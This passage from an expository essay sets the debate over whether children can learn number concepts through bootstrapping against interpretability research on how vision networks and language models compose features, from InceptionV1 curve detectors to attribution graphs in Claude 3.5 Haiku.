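The concepts a child starts with might already be enough to express exact numbers, because logic can do so without number words. A bowl holds exactly two crackers if it holds a cracker and a different cracker, and every cracker in it is one of those. The formula for seven follows the same pattern, with 21 clauses to state that no two of the seven crackers are the same one. A child who could freely combine SOME, EVERY, NOT and SAME could therefore express EXACTLY SEVEN before she learned the word. Arithmetic as a whole requires more. Carey notes that propositional logic provably cannot express it, while the logic of "all" and "some" can, given the principle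 that sets which match one to one have the same number.

Carey concedes that *The Origin of Concepts* did not consider what logic infants have. If their logic turned out to be enough for arithmetic, she would "certainly back away" from the claim that learning to count increases expressive power, and would say only that she had described how arithmetic becomes manifest. She does not expect this. She guesses that infants' logic is mostly implicit in how they process representations, so they cannot use it to build formulas. She also points out that mathematicians constructed the integers from logic only after some two thousand years of work on formal logic.

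The history is weak evidence, because people often use a concept for centuries before anyone can analyse it. The finding that four-year-olds do not yet apply the matching principle to number words is better evidence, because a child would need that principle before building arithmetic in this way. But the formula for exactly seven does not depend on the matching principle, so the question remains open for the concept that Carey says is new.

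The concession covers only number. If KANGAROO is a primitive concept and people acquire it as Carey describes, expressive power grows whatever logic infants have. Rey ultimately allows that learning can increase a child's "functioning psychological expressive power", which he thinks is Carey's real concern, but not the semantic expressive power that concerned Fodor. He also suspects that people in this debate are bothered less by the innateness of concepts than by the claim, which Carey and Fodor both accept, that single-word concepts have no internal structure.

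### Whether the child must already understand "one more"

Rey also objects that an analogy can help only someone who understands it. To see that moving one step along the count list is like adding one thing to a set, a child has to represent both. But the idea of adding one seems to be what she is trying to learn.

Carey agrees that the child must have both structures before aligning them, but replies that bootstrapping includes the long period in which the child memorises the list and builds stored models of small sets. To notice the pattern, the child then needs only to take two things from three, and one from two, and find one left each time. Carey says that both the tracking system and approximate magnitudes support this subtraction. But by her own account the magnitude system has no symbol for exactly one, so the subtraction must depend on the tracking system. That system can hold only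 three or four things, so the child still lacks the successor function, the rule that leads from any whole number to the next. In Carey's most careful wording, the child concludes that if she adds one thing to a set and counts again, she will end on the next word in her list.

A child can register one more cracker in a small set without any concept of SEVEN, which answers the charge of circularity. But the conclusion the child then draws applies to any set she can count and any word in her count list. Carey does not explain how a child becomes able to frame such a general conclusion, and the answer again depends on the child's logic.

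Carey thinks that aligning two structures requires no conscious insight, and she cites an experiment by Livingstone and colleagues on four young rhesus macaques. On some days, the monkeys chose between two arrays of 1 to 21 dots. On others, they chose between two symbols from an arbitrary list of 21, made up of the numerals 1 to 9 followed by letters. They received one pulse of juice or water for each dot in the chosen array, or a number of pulses equal to the chosen symbol's position in the list. When the monkeys first had to choose between dots and a symbol, such as four dots and "7", they picked whichever would bring more liquid.

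The monkeys may have just compared the two drinks they expected, which would require no analogy between the list and the dots. Carey replies that, if so, their choices between symbols should have become less accurate for larger amounts, as their choices between dot arrays did, but accuracy with symbols did not decline. Even on her reading, the monkeys aligned two orders they had already learned, without working out the exact number that a new symbol stood for.

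### A count list that starts over

Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, imagine three-year-old twins, Fran and Jan. Both can recite the number words up to "nine" and know what "one", "two" and "three" mean. Both then infer that each number word stands for one more than the word before it. Fran goes on to learn ordinary English counting. A "diabolic parent" teaches Jan a system that restarts after nine, so she says "none" for ten cookies, "one" for eleven, and "one" again for twenty-one. Whenever someone adds a cookie, Jan moves to the next word in her sequence, so she follows the inference as strictly as Fran does. But her system has only ten numbers, and each of them comes after another. Rips and colleagues conclude that the inference cannot be what gives Fran the concept of the natural numbers.

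They list three conditions that would have to be added: there is a first number that follows no other, no two numbers have the same successor, and every number can be reached from the first by repeated steps. The mathematician Richard Dedekind used these conditions as axioms to define the natural numbers. A child who knew these axioms would already have the concept of natural number and would not need bootstrapping.

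Rey connects the difficulty to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman defined "grue" to apply to things that are green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so this evidence alone cannot explain why people expect the next one to be green.

Carey answers Rey that every theory of learning faces Goodman's puzzle. She says that neither children nor Alex the parrot had good grounds for their leap, and that psychologists should find out what in fact narrows their guesses. Rey asks, for example, why a child doesn't take "five" to be the name of a particular set. Carey replies that by that age children can recognise names from their place in a sentence, and have noticed that number words behave like "some" and "all". Rey also asks why the child doesn't suppose that the numbers start over after "five". The memorised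 list helps here, because a child who recites "five, six, seven" knows that the words do not restart there.

But Rips and colleagues deny that their problem is Goodman's. The emeralds support rival predictions about the next emerald, whereas the twins have no rival predictions to choose from, because neither of them knows any word after "nine" and "the next word" has no definite meaning for them beyond that point. Their paper *Do children learn the integers by induction?* (2008) compares the twins with Wolfgang, a boy learning the notes of the C major scale. He knows the names C, D, E and F, and correctly infers that each new name belongs to the next white key on the piano, but he doesn't know that the names start again after seven.

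Margolis and Laurence objected that the twins story works only if Jan's "one" was vague from the beginning, because if it meant exactly one, it could not come to cover eleven as well. Rips and colleagues answer that young children often revise word meanings. A child may at first use "shoe" only for shoes that nobody is wearing. Rips and colleagues then construct a system in which "one" to "nine" keep their ordinary meanings, but "ten" comes after both "nine" and "nineteen". Each word still means one more than whatever comes before it, so "ten" stands for ten, twenty, thirty and so on, and "eleven" for eleven, twenty-one, thirty-one and so on.

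Real children sometimes believe in such loops. Rips and colleagues quote an interview from P. M. Hartnett's 1991 thesis in which a child aged six years and two months said that numbers go up to "million and ninety-nine" and then return to zero. When the interviewer suggested that there was a number after that, the child replied, "Well, I wish there was a million and one hundred, but there isn't."

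The objection succeeds against any claim that one inference at the age of three or four yields all the natural numbers. Carey no longer makes that claim. In *Math Schemata and the Origins of Number Representations* (2008), she agreed with much of what Rips and his colleagues had written in a related article, and described simple counting as the first schema that represents "even a finite subset" of the natural numbers. The objection is much weaker for SEVEN, because a child with a list of ten words has a different word for each size of set up to ten, and "seven" still means exactly seven in the looping system that begins at "ten". How children later come to reject loops remains unexplained. They presumably need to learn how their language makes new number words out of old ones, a skill that Rips and colleagues call advanced counting.

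### A program that learns to count

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, wrote a program to show that bootstrapping can be mathematically precise and need not presuppose the natural numbers. The program receives sets of objects paired with number words and looks for a rule that gives the right word for each set. It builds candidate rules from 15 primitives. Three of these test whether a set has exactly one, two or three members. Others remove members from a set, combine sets, perform logical operations such as AND and IF, or find the word before or after a given word in the count list. The last primitive lets a rule apply itself to another set, which makes the rule recursive. None of the primitives adds one to a number.

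The program eventually learns a rule for choosing the number word for a set. If the set has one member, the program answers "one". Otherwise, it takes one member away, uses the same rule to find the word for what is left, and answers with the next word in the list.

Suppose the set is a bear, a duck and a car. It has more than one member, so the rule removes the bear and then finds the word for the remaining two toys by the same steps. That set also has more than one member, so the rule removes the duck, leaving only the car. The word for a single thing is "one", so the word for the duck and the car is the next number word, "two", and the word for all three toys is the next word after that, "three". The same few instructions work for a set of seven or ten.

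The program judges each rule by Bayes' theorem:

P(rule | data) ∝ P(data | rule) × P(rule)

The last term is the rule's plausibility before any evidence, which is higher for short rules and much lower for recursive ones. The other term on the right measures how well the rule predicts the words that go with the sets. With a list of ten words and the paper's usual setting for errors in the data, the word actually heard has a probability of 0.775 if the rule gives that word and 0.025 if it gives a different one. If the rule gives no answer, the probability is 0.1, because the program then treats all ten words as equally likely. The word heard is therefore four times as likely under a rule that gives no answer as under one that gives a wrong answer, which is why the program leaves the larger numbers undefined at first.

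These figures also explain the sudden leap. The recursive rule competes with a rule that covers only sets of one, two and three. Each example of a larger set with its correct word multiplies the odds of the recursive rule over the limited one by 0.775/0.1 = 7.75. In the main simulation, the penalty for recursion is a factor of e^25, or about 72 billion. Leaving aside mislabelled sets and differences in the length of the rules, it takes 13 such examples to outweigh the penalty, since 7.75^12 is only about 47 billion. The program then prefers the recursive rule, which gives it a word for every set up to ten.

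To make the data realistic, Piantadosi and colleagues took the frequencies of number words from recorded speech around children aged 20 to 40 months, in which "one" is by far the most common. The program passed through the one-knower, two-knower and three-knower stages before it reached the recursive rule, which ranked first among more than 11,000 candidates. The timing of this leap depends on the penalty, which the researchers chose. Without any extra penalty, the program makes the leap too early, soon after it learns "one".

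They also tested loops by giving the program data in which sets of six went with "one", sets of seven with "two" and so on, and it learned this system too. With ordinary data it favored ordinary counting, because the looping rule is longer and predicts the wrong words for larger sets. This is a good reply to the story of Jan, but they acknowledge two limits. Looping rules are long only because the program has no primitive for looping, and the program does not explain how a child learns that the count list never returns to an earlier word.

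*Can statistical learning bootstrap the integers?* (Rips and colleagues, 2013) argues that the program does not bootstrap in Carey's sense. It recombines primitives into hypotheses and confirms them statistically, which is how Fodor said all learning works. The paper adds that what the program learns is compatible with numbers that stop at ten or return to one after ten. Carey agrees that the program learns differently from the children she describes. It could learn the full counting rule without first learning "one" or "two", whereas on her account each of those meanings contributes to the next step. She also objects that its designers chose the 15 primitives in advance. A child knows much more about number than that, and the search would become unmanageable if the program had to try combinations of everything a child knows. Alex, who had no count list, could not have learned "seven" in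 this way.

Piantadosi and colleagues say that novelty in development comes from composition, and that the underlying system of representation can stay the same. Their program therefore replaces bootstrapping with combination. It shows that a learner with these 15 primitives would gain no expressive power by learning to count, because the counting rule could already be built from them. The simulation cannot establish whether children have these primitives.

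One of the program's primitives, the operation that finds the next number word, works on a memorised list that no newborn has. Without that list, the program could not build the counting rule. If expressive power does increase, it may therefore increase when a two-year-old learns to recite "one, two, three" by rote, before the inference Carey describes. A Fodorian could answer that the list is only a string of sounds, each of which the child could already represent, and that an ordered string is just another combination of them.

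There is evidence that children do not learn the way the program does. The program makes the transition only when it has seen sets that its current rule does not cover, so more examples of one, two and three should not help a three-knower. But Das, Cheyette and colleagues, in *One is a dot, two is a pair, three is a trend*, cite training experiments in which extra practice at counting small sets sped up the transition, as Carey would predict.

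Das and colleagues built a model that is closer to Carey's account. It treats the count list as ordered symbols with no operations of their own. After the model has linked "one", "two" and "three" to small sets, it can save memory by storing one rule, that the next word always goes with one more object, instead of three unrelated meanings. The tracking system cannot extend this pattern past four, so the model creates a new kind of representation in which "five" means the result of adding one to four, with no picture of five things. They present this as an answer to Fodor, because earlier programs had the necessary representations built in. But their model relies on a general ability to define new recursive kinds of data, and it selects from 75 candidate systems that the researchers specified. Fodor could raise the same objection to those systems as to the 256 meanings of "dax".

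### Storing combinations for reuse

In *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* (2024), Zhao, Lucas and Bramley use "bootstrapping" for something more modest. They describe a learner who stores useful combinations and reuses each one as a single building block. The set of building blocks grows, and the order in which the learner sees the evidence begins to affect what they learn.

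The "dax" example shows why. Suppose a learner can only search through formulas that contain a single AND or OR, and the concept to be learned is (SMALL OR RED) AND ROUND. If she has already learned SMALL OR RED and stored it as DAX, she can find the formula DAX AND ROUND. If she hasn't learned DAX first, she can't find the concept. She may settle for ROUND, which correctly classifies seven of the eight kinds of object, and then build later guesses on that mistake.

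People behave similarly. In an earlier experiment from the same group, *Powering up causal generalization* (2022), participants identified a compound concept only when the training examples came in a helpful order. In the 2024 paper's four experiments, people who saw the same evidence in different orders drew systematically different conclusions. The model with a growing store reproduced this pattern, but a standard Bayesian learner without such a store did not, and neither did familiar models that categorize examples without explicit formulas.

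None of this enlarges the closure, since DAX AND ROUND was always one of the 256 categories. Rule and Piantadosi point out that researchers who build such models often call any stored name a primitive, even if it abbreviates a long combination. In Fodor's sense it is still complex. Storing such names does let a learner with limited time and memory reach more concepts. This changes what a person can think at a given time, and it may be all that Rey means by functioning expressive power, but it is less than Carey claims for SEVEN.

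### Beck's defence

In his 2017 article "Can Bootstrapping Explain Concept Learning?", the philosopher Jacob Beck tries to show how bootstrapping could produce a concept without presupposing it. He argues that constraints on how a learner uses an empty symbol, some in the mind and some outside it, can give the symbol a new role in thought, and that the symbol gains a meaning along with that role.

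When a child learns to count, for example, adults teach her to say one word for each object, always in the same order, and correct her if she skips an object or points to it twice. Her own tracking system keeps the objects distinct. As long as she obeys these constraints, she ends on "seven" whenever there are exactly seven things, and only then. Her use of the word therefore depends on an exact number before anything in her mind stands for that number. Carey makes a similar point when she writes that the child ends up with symbols for information that had "previously existed only as constraints on computations".

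Bootstrapping avoids circularity only if we can describe every step without crediting the child with the concept she is acquiring. Reciting, pointing and matching small sets all pass this test. So does the final inference, if its content is only that one more object takes the count to the next word. Beck's defence is convincing up to this point, but it also requires that a symbol's role can determine what the symbol means, which Fodor denied. A turnstile's counter also reaches 7 exactly when seven people have gone through, and nobody credits it with a concept. A child differs from a turnstile in how much else she can do with the number. At first that may be little, since many cardinal-principle knowers do not yet understand the "one more" rule. If Beck is right, "seven" probably gains its meaning gradually over several years.

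In *Bootstrapping of integer concepts*, Pantsar (2021) says that Beck dismisses the worry about loops and other deviant readings of the list of number words. Pantsar thinks a stronger version of the worry needs an answer and can be given one. Beck's own principle suggests that the worry has force beyond the end of the list a child can already recite. The practice of counting fixes which word goes with which set within that list, but she has no practice beyond it yet, so nothing in her use of number words decides between Fran's continuation and Jan's.

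## How a vision network builds curve detectors from edge and line detectors

The dispute about number is hard to settle partly because nobody can inspect the representations a child starts with, or watch her combine them. A trained network is easier to study because researchers can read every weight, trace a feature back to the pixels, and change a connection to see what happens. They have done this most thoroughly for the curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Its designers trained it to name the main object in photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The labels include about a hundred dog breeds, but none of them is for curves, so the network's curve detectors arose only because they helped it name objects.

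A group at OpenAI published its studies of the vision network InceptionV1 in 2020 and 2021. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) introduced the method of working out what single units respond to and using that to interpret the weights between them. They call a set of features and the weights that connect them a circuit. InceptionV1 is small and old by today's standards, but its curve circuit is still the clearest example of feature composition, in which a network computes later features from earlier ones.

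### From edges to lines to curves

Most units in the first layer respond to a contrast between two colours or to an edge at a particular angle. An edge detector has positive weights on one side of a line and negative weights on the other, so its output is large when the image is light on the positive side and dark on the negative side.

Edge detectors usually come in pairs with opposite weights. In the second layer, some units add the outputs of both and so respond to an edge whichever side is dark. This works because ReLU replaces negative sums with zero. Suppose an edge with light on the left gives one detector a sum of 3 and its partner a sum of −3. After ReLU, the outputs are 3 and 0. With light on the right, they are 0 and 3, so the total is 3 either way. Without ReLU, the two outputs would add up to zero for every image.

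In the third layer, about a quarter of the units respond to lines. Others respond to corners or very small curves by combining short edges placed end to end. The fourth layer, mixed3a, contains detectors for larger curves, but each also responds weakly to its curve turned upside down. In the fifth layer, mixed3b, that weak response is gone. Ten units there respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. Together they have to cover a full 360 degrees because a curve, unlike a straight line, looks different after half a turn.

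A toy unit shows how such a detector can work. Five edge detectors lie along an arch, each set to the arch's angle at that point, and each outputs 1 if its edge is present and 0 otherwise. The curve unit adds the five outputs, each with a weight of 1, then subtracts 3 and applies ReLU. A complete arch gives 5 − 3 = 2. If a leaf hides part of the arch and only four detectors match, the output is 1. A straight line that matches two of them gives −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The unit responds to six of the 32 possible combinations of detector outputs, the one with all five detectors on and the five with a single detector off.

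Gravel or fur could produce the same output from this toy unit as a perfect arch, because it contains edges at every angle and could switch on all five detectors. Negative weights solve this problem. Suppose each of the five points also has a detector for small curves that bend the opposite way, and the unit gives each of these detectors a weight of −1. Gravel switches on all ten detectors, so the sum is 5 − 5 − 3 = −3 and the output is 0, while the arch still gives 2.

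The learned weights follow much the same plan, except that the main inputs are line detectors and early curve detectors instead of plain edges. A 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position, links an early curve detector to a full one. Olah and colleagues found that when both have the same preferred orientation, the positive weights in the grid form an arc with the shape of the curve, and the weights around it are negative or close to zero. An early detector therefore adds to the sum when it detects a short piece of curve tangent to the arc at that point. Early detectors for the opposing orientation have negative weights all along the arc. The whole pattern rotates with the full detector's preferred orientation.

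The grids simplify the network slightly. The network computes this step in two stages with a ReLU between them, but the researchers made the grids by multiplying the two sets of weights together and leaving out the ReLU.

### Evidence that the units detect curves

Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these units detect curves. Four of them concern what the units respond to. If a program adjusts the pixels of an image to raise a unit's activation as far as possible, it produces a curve, even when it must also make its images differ from one another. The ImageNet photographs that activate a unit most strongly contain curves at the expected orientation, while those that activate it moderately tend to contain flatter or tilted ones. Artificial drawings of curves can raise the activation as much as 24 standard deviations above its average, whereas straight lines and sharp corners have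 much less effect. Finally, rotating a photograph that activates one unit weakens that unit's response and strengthens the response of the unit for the next orientation.

The remaining arguments come from the circuit. The weights amount to a workable method for detecting curves. The units feed into later detectors for things with curves, such as circles, spirals and curved surfaces. The researchers also made curve detectors by setting the weights themselves.

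Strong activations are good evidence of a curve, but they are rare. One member of the group labelled more than 800 photographs without seeing how strongly one of the curve detectors had responded to them. The labels matched the activations well. But when the researchers weighted each level of activation by its size and frequency, curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55 per cent of the total. They attribute the rest to noise and to faint curves that the labeller missed, many of which they found when they looked at the photographs more closely.

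Response tests show only that the units sort images well. The circuit also shows how the network combines detectors for lines and small curves into detectors for larger curves, which is the evidence needed to address the dispute about composition.

### A copy written by hand

For the hand-written version, the researchers wrote a small Python program to fill in the weights of an empty network. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, calls this a "clean room" reimplementation because they worked from their understanding of the circuit and did not copy the learned weights. The program sets about 50,000 weights for hundreds of units in five layers, from edges up to curves. The researchers didn't have to choose each weight separately, because the units in a family are roughly rotated copies of one another and one rule can cover all of them. This leaves about a fiftieth as much to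 understand.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, compared the hand-made units with the learned ones on artificial curves with a range of radii and orientations, and found that they responded similarly. This is better evidence than a description of the weights would be, because a program that left out something essential would not detect curves, while a description could still sound right.

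The hand-made units are less robust than the learned ones, which respond to a curve almost regardless of its brightness, colour or texture. The learned units also have properties that nobody has fully explained, such as a slight preference for short lines at right angles to the curve. Each learned unit has large weights that the researchers understand and many small ones that they don't, and some of the small weights may account for the difference between the learned and hand-made units.

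The recipe, whether or not it counts as a definition, can detect a clean drawing of a curve but cannot reproduce everything the learned unit does. The learned units also have weaknesses, since changes to a drawing that a person can barely see can shift their activation by several standard deviations.

### Dog heads and cars

In later layers, InceptionV1 combines parts of objects. One four-layer circuit detects dog heads. It has separate units for heads that face left and heads that face right, rather than units that respond to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. The two cases stay separate over three layers, and at each step the units for one direction inhibit those for the other. The last units in the circuit take input from both and respond to a head facing either way. A unit for a head with a neck responds only if the head is on the correct side of the neck.

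In a simplified version, each side outputs its own evidence minus the other side's, with ReLU applied, and a final unit adds the two outputs. A head facing left gives 1 − 0 = 1 on the left side and 0 on the right, for a total of 1. Equally strong evidence for both directions gives 0 on each side and a total of 0. So the final unit computes something like "left or right, but not both", which is easy to express with AND, OR and NOT. In the real circuit, eyes, fur and snouts also influence the final units by more direct routes. But the separate cases still affect the network's answers, since it misclassified animals that faced right when Olah's group removed the unit for right-facing heads and necks.

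In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) used a newer method to find a similar arrangement in the same network. One feature for animals facing left and another for animals facing right both feed a more general feature for animal faces. That feature then helps to produce three more specific ones, one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two for dog legs.

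A car detector in the middle layer mixed4c responds to wheels at the bottom of its field of view and car windows at the top. As with the dog heads, the arrangement of the parts matters as well as their presence, so a list such as WHEELS AND WINDOWS would describe the unit badly. A closer description would also need a relation like ABOVE, which in this network comes from the positions of the weights in the grid, not from a separate unit.

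### Units that respond to unrelated things

Mixed4c has a car unit, but in the next layer the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly respond to other things, especially dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and they think it lets a network represent more features than it has units. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same photograph, later layers can tell them apart by the pattern of activation across several units.

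Superposition would also explain why some units respond to unrelated things. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The images that a program draws to activate the unit contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, which suggests that it isn't responding to a subtle property they all share. Weights between such units are hard to interpret. If two connected units each respond to five unrelated things, the single weight between them has to stand for 25 possible connections.

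Olah estimated in 2020 that his group understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80 per cent of the units in the early layers. The neat examples therefore come from the part of the network that is easiest to interpret. They show that this kind of composition happens, but not that the whole network works this way.

Mixed units also make it harder to compare features with concepts. A person can think about cats without thinking about cars, so a unit that responds to both is a poor candidate for the concept CAT. But a feature can also be a direction that combines several units, and researchers have since looked for directions that respond to only one thing.

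### How many curve features there are

The usual tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a larger set of directions, only a few of which may be active at once. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained autoencoders on the network's first five layers. Some of the directions in mixed3b matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to curves at orientations between those the known detectors covered. Gorton also examined a unit that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into a left curve, a right curve and a leftover double curve. With a stronger penalty on the number of active directions, the double curve shrank and the two single curves grew, which suggests that the double curve was an artefact.

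The extra curve detectors could be artefacts too. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders on points spread evenly around a circle. The more directions an autoencoder had, the more finely it divided the same circle, because narrower arcs slightly improved its training score. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the autoencoders stopped dividing the circle in this way. The researchers leave open which case real networks resemble.

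*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct answer for curves in InceptionV1, using autoencoders that work with groups of directions instead of single ones. One group was active for curves at every orientation. When the researchers rotated an artificial curve through a full turn, the group's activations moved around a closed loop. Three patterns made up 89 per cent of the variation: one that repeats every full turn (59 per cent), one that repeats every half turn (18 per cent) and one that repeats every third of a turn (12 per cent). The half-turn pattern is the same for an arch and a bowl, which would explain why some curve units respond to both.

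Fel and colleagues conclude that the original units and Gorton's additions are fragments of a single continuous representation of orientation. Their result depends partly on their method, which is designed to find groups, just as Gorton's is designed to find single directions. But in DINOv3, a much newer vision model, they found that small groups describe the activations more compactly than single directions do, which is a reason to prefer groups.

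InceptionV1 might therefore have acquired ten curve features, or more than ten, or one feature with a continuous range of values. Anyone who claims that training gives a network new primitives has to say what counts as one primitive. A similar question arises for human concepts, since a person can notice a slight tilt in a curve without having a separate concept for each angle.

### Curves in other networks

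Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in every substantial vision model they examined carefully, including the older AlexNet, though they said they had only anecdotal evidence that the same features form across networks. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, a later article in the same series, notes that curve detectors were already known from the visual cortex of animals. But training also produces features that people don't already have words for. The article describes fifteen units in mixed3a that nobody had expected. They respond to fine detail on one side and smooth, blurry patterns on the other, which probably helps the network find the boundary between an object and an out-of-focus background.

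The original study of ten curve units took months, and *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) describes manual analysis of weights and activations as impractical for large vision models. Researchers have increasingly turned to automatic searches. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) searched vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and pass information between them. For each class of object, such as zebras, they tested connections one at a time and removed those the network could do without and still recognise the class. They replaced each removed connection's signal with the signal from a copy of the photograph with the object painted out. The remaining circuits preserved the network's performance with a small fraction of its connections. Such a circuit shows the route information takes but not what the features along it represent, so it is less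 useful than the curve circuit as evidence about composition.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) combines automatic search with about 6,600 hand-labelled features. It reports curve detectors in an early layer of a transformer that together cover all angles. The study traced the inputs to one of these, a detector of upper-half curves, back through the layers. Colour contrasts feed a line detector, lines feed a simple curve detector, and lines and curves together feed the final one. The order is much the same as in InceptionV1, even though the two networks have very different designs. The method estimates how much each feature influences later ones but doesn't explain the steps that pass information between patches, so it only partly explains how the network builds the curve detector.

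The same study followed the recognition of a Granny Smith apple. Features for green appear in the first layers, features for round shapes in a middle layer, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths a few layers later. The last feature resembles GREEN AND ROUND, which Fodor's learner could build by combining two primitives.

The transformer's feature for freight cars takes its main inputs from features for containers, wheels and graffiti. Graffiti isn't part of what makes something a freight car, but freight cars in ImageNet photographs often have it. For seven classes with such misleading associations, the researchers switched off the feature responsible. The network's accuracy barely changed, at about 85 per cent, but its score for telling real members of a class from images that contained only the misleading feature rose from 0.854 to 0.904, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

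## Layered features in language models and the order in which they form

A vision network can build curve detectors from line detectors because a curve visibly consists of short lines. It is less obvious what a feature for Texas, or for plural nouns, could consist of. Language models do compute some features from others, but the evidence is less direct than for the curve circuit, and most of it comes from networks that have finished training, so it does not show how the features arose. Saying that higher features build on lower ones could mean that they appear later in training, that the trained network computes them from the lower ones, or that the network could not have learned them without the lower ones. Carey makes the third kind of claim about children, who on her account cannot acquire the concept SEVEN without first learning a count list and the meanings of the first few number words.

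### How researchers extract features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Most current models are transformers, which keep a long list of numbers for each token. Every layer adds to those numbers. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens, while MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each token separately. As in InceptionV1, single units often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers usually look for directions that combine many units.

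A sparse autoencoder, the tool Gorton used on InceptionV1, does this in two steps. For each feature in its dictionary, an encoder computes a weighted sum of the layer's activations and sets the result to zero if it is too low. A decoder then multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to rebuild the original activations. Training adjusts both parts to make this total as small as possible:

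reconstruction error + λ × penalty for active features

The researcher chooses λ, which sets how strongly training favours using few features at a time.

Whether a layer seems to hold one feature or a combination of two depends partly on the size of the autoencoder's dictionary. Suppose a layer has two units, with activations of 3 and 4. An autoencoder with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild these exactly with two active features, at strengths 3 and 4. If its dictionary also contains the direction (0.6, 0.8), it can rebuild them exactly with that feature alone, at strength 5, and the sparsity penalty favours this solution.

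An autoencoder describes what a layer contains, but not how the network gets from one layer to the next. To study that, researchers use a transcoder, which learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so that the transcoder's features can stand in for the layer's units. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) developed the cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the predicted output of that layer and all later ones. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each token on average. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages of text that activate it most strongly.

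### How attribution graphs work

If the transcoder takes the place of the model's MLP layers, the result is a replacement model built out of features. It does not behave exactly like the original, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt they study. They copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on every earlier one, and hold them fixed. They also add "error nodes" that supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The corrected version gives the same output as the original, and in it the direct effect of one feature on another is simple to calculate:

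contribution = activation of the source feature × weight from source to target

A feature becomes active if the contributions to it add up to more than its threshold. An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions, from the tokens of the prompt through the features to the predicted word.

In this example with invented numbers, a feature that makes the model output "Austin" has a threshold of 3. A Texas feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2. A feature for naming a capital, with an activation of 3 and a weight of 1, contributes 3. An error node contributes −1. The total is 4, so the Austin feature is active. Without the Texas feature the total would be 2, and without the capital feature it would be 1, both below the threshold. The Austin feature therefore behaves roughly like a logical AND of the two, just as the toy curve unit required several edges at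 once.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of such connections. A program removes the features with the least influence on the output. This typically leaves about a tenth of the features, which together explain about a fifth less of the behaviour. Researchers then manually group features with similar meanings.

One graph in *Circuit Tracing* closely resembles the curve circuit, because the model's output, an acronym, is made up of smaller parts. The prompt was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". Features for each of the last three words in the name promoted features for saying that word's initial in the right position. These promoted a feature for saying "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model could hardly have memorised its acronym.

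### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". The model could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence, or it could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin.

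In the attribution graph, features for Dallas promote features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" promote features for naming a capital, and these combine with the Texas features to promote "say Austin". The graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use the two-step path and a shortcut at the same time.

The researchers tested this in the original model by inhibiting groups of features, setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activation. When they inhibited the Dallas features, activity in the Texas features fell, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the features for the word "capital", the features for naming a capital became weaker and the Texas features hardly changed. When they inhibited the features for naming a capital, the model continued with something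 other than a capital.

They also swapped the intermediate step. When they replaced Dallas with Oakland, the graph had the same form, with features for California leading to "Sacramento". The researchers recorded the California features, then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". The later part of the circuit therefore takes the state features as input and produces the matching capital. Swaps with places other than US states also changed the answer, but some worked only when the researchers activated the new features more strongly.

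The swap is the best evidence in this case that the model computes one feature from another. Some of the other results are less informative than they look, because the method fixes activations in earlier layers at chosen values, which guarantees certain effects on other features. So Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's final answer.

In this chain, the network gets from Dallas to Texas through a stored fact. Dallas is not a component of Texas in the way that a short line is a component of a curve. The step from Texas and "capital" to Austin is closer to ordinary composition because it depends on both inputs, as the meaning of "the capital of Texas" depends on both of its nouns. The network still needs another stored fact to get from that description to the city.

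Lindsey and colleagues found that most paths start with features for particular tokens, pass through more abstract features in the middle and end with features for producing particular tokens, so abstraction doesn't simply increase from layer to layer. Some connections also skip many layers. For example, an equals sign registered in the first layer can directly raise the probability of certain numbers in the output. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, likewise found that semantic features can unexpectedly become active again from layer to layer. A "higher" feature in a language model is therefore a more abstract one, not necessarily one in a later layer.

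### What the graphs leave out

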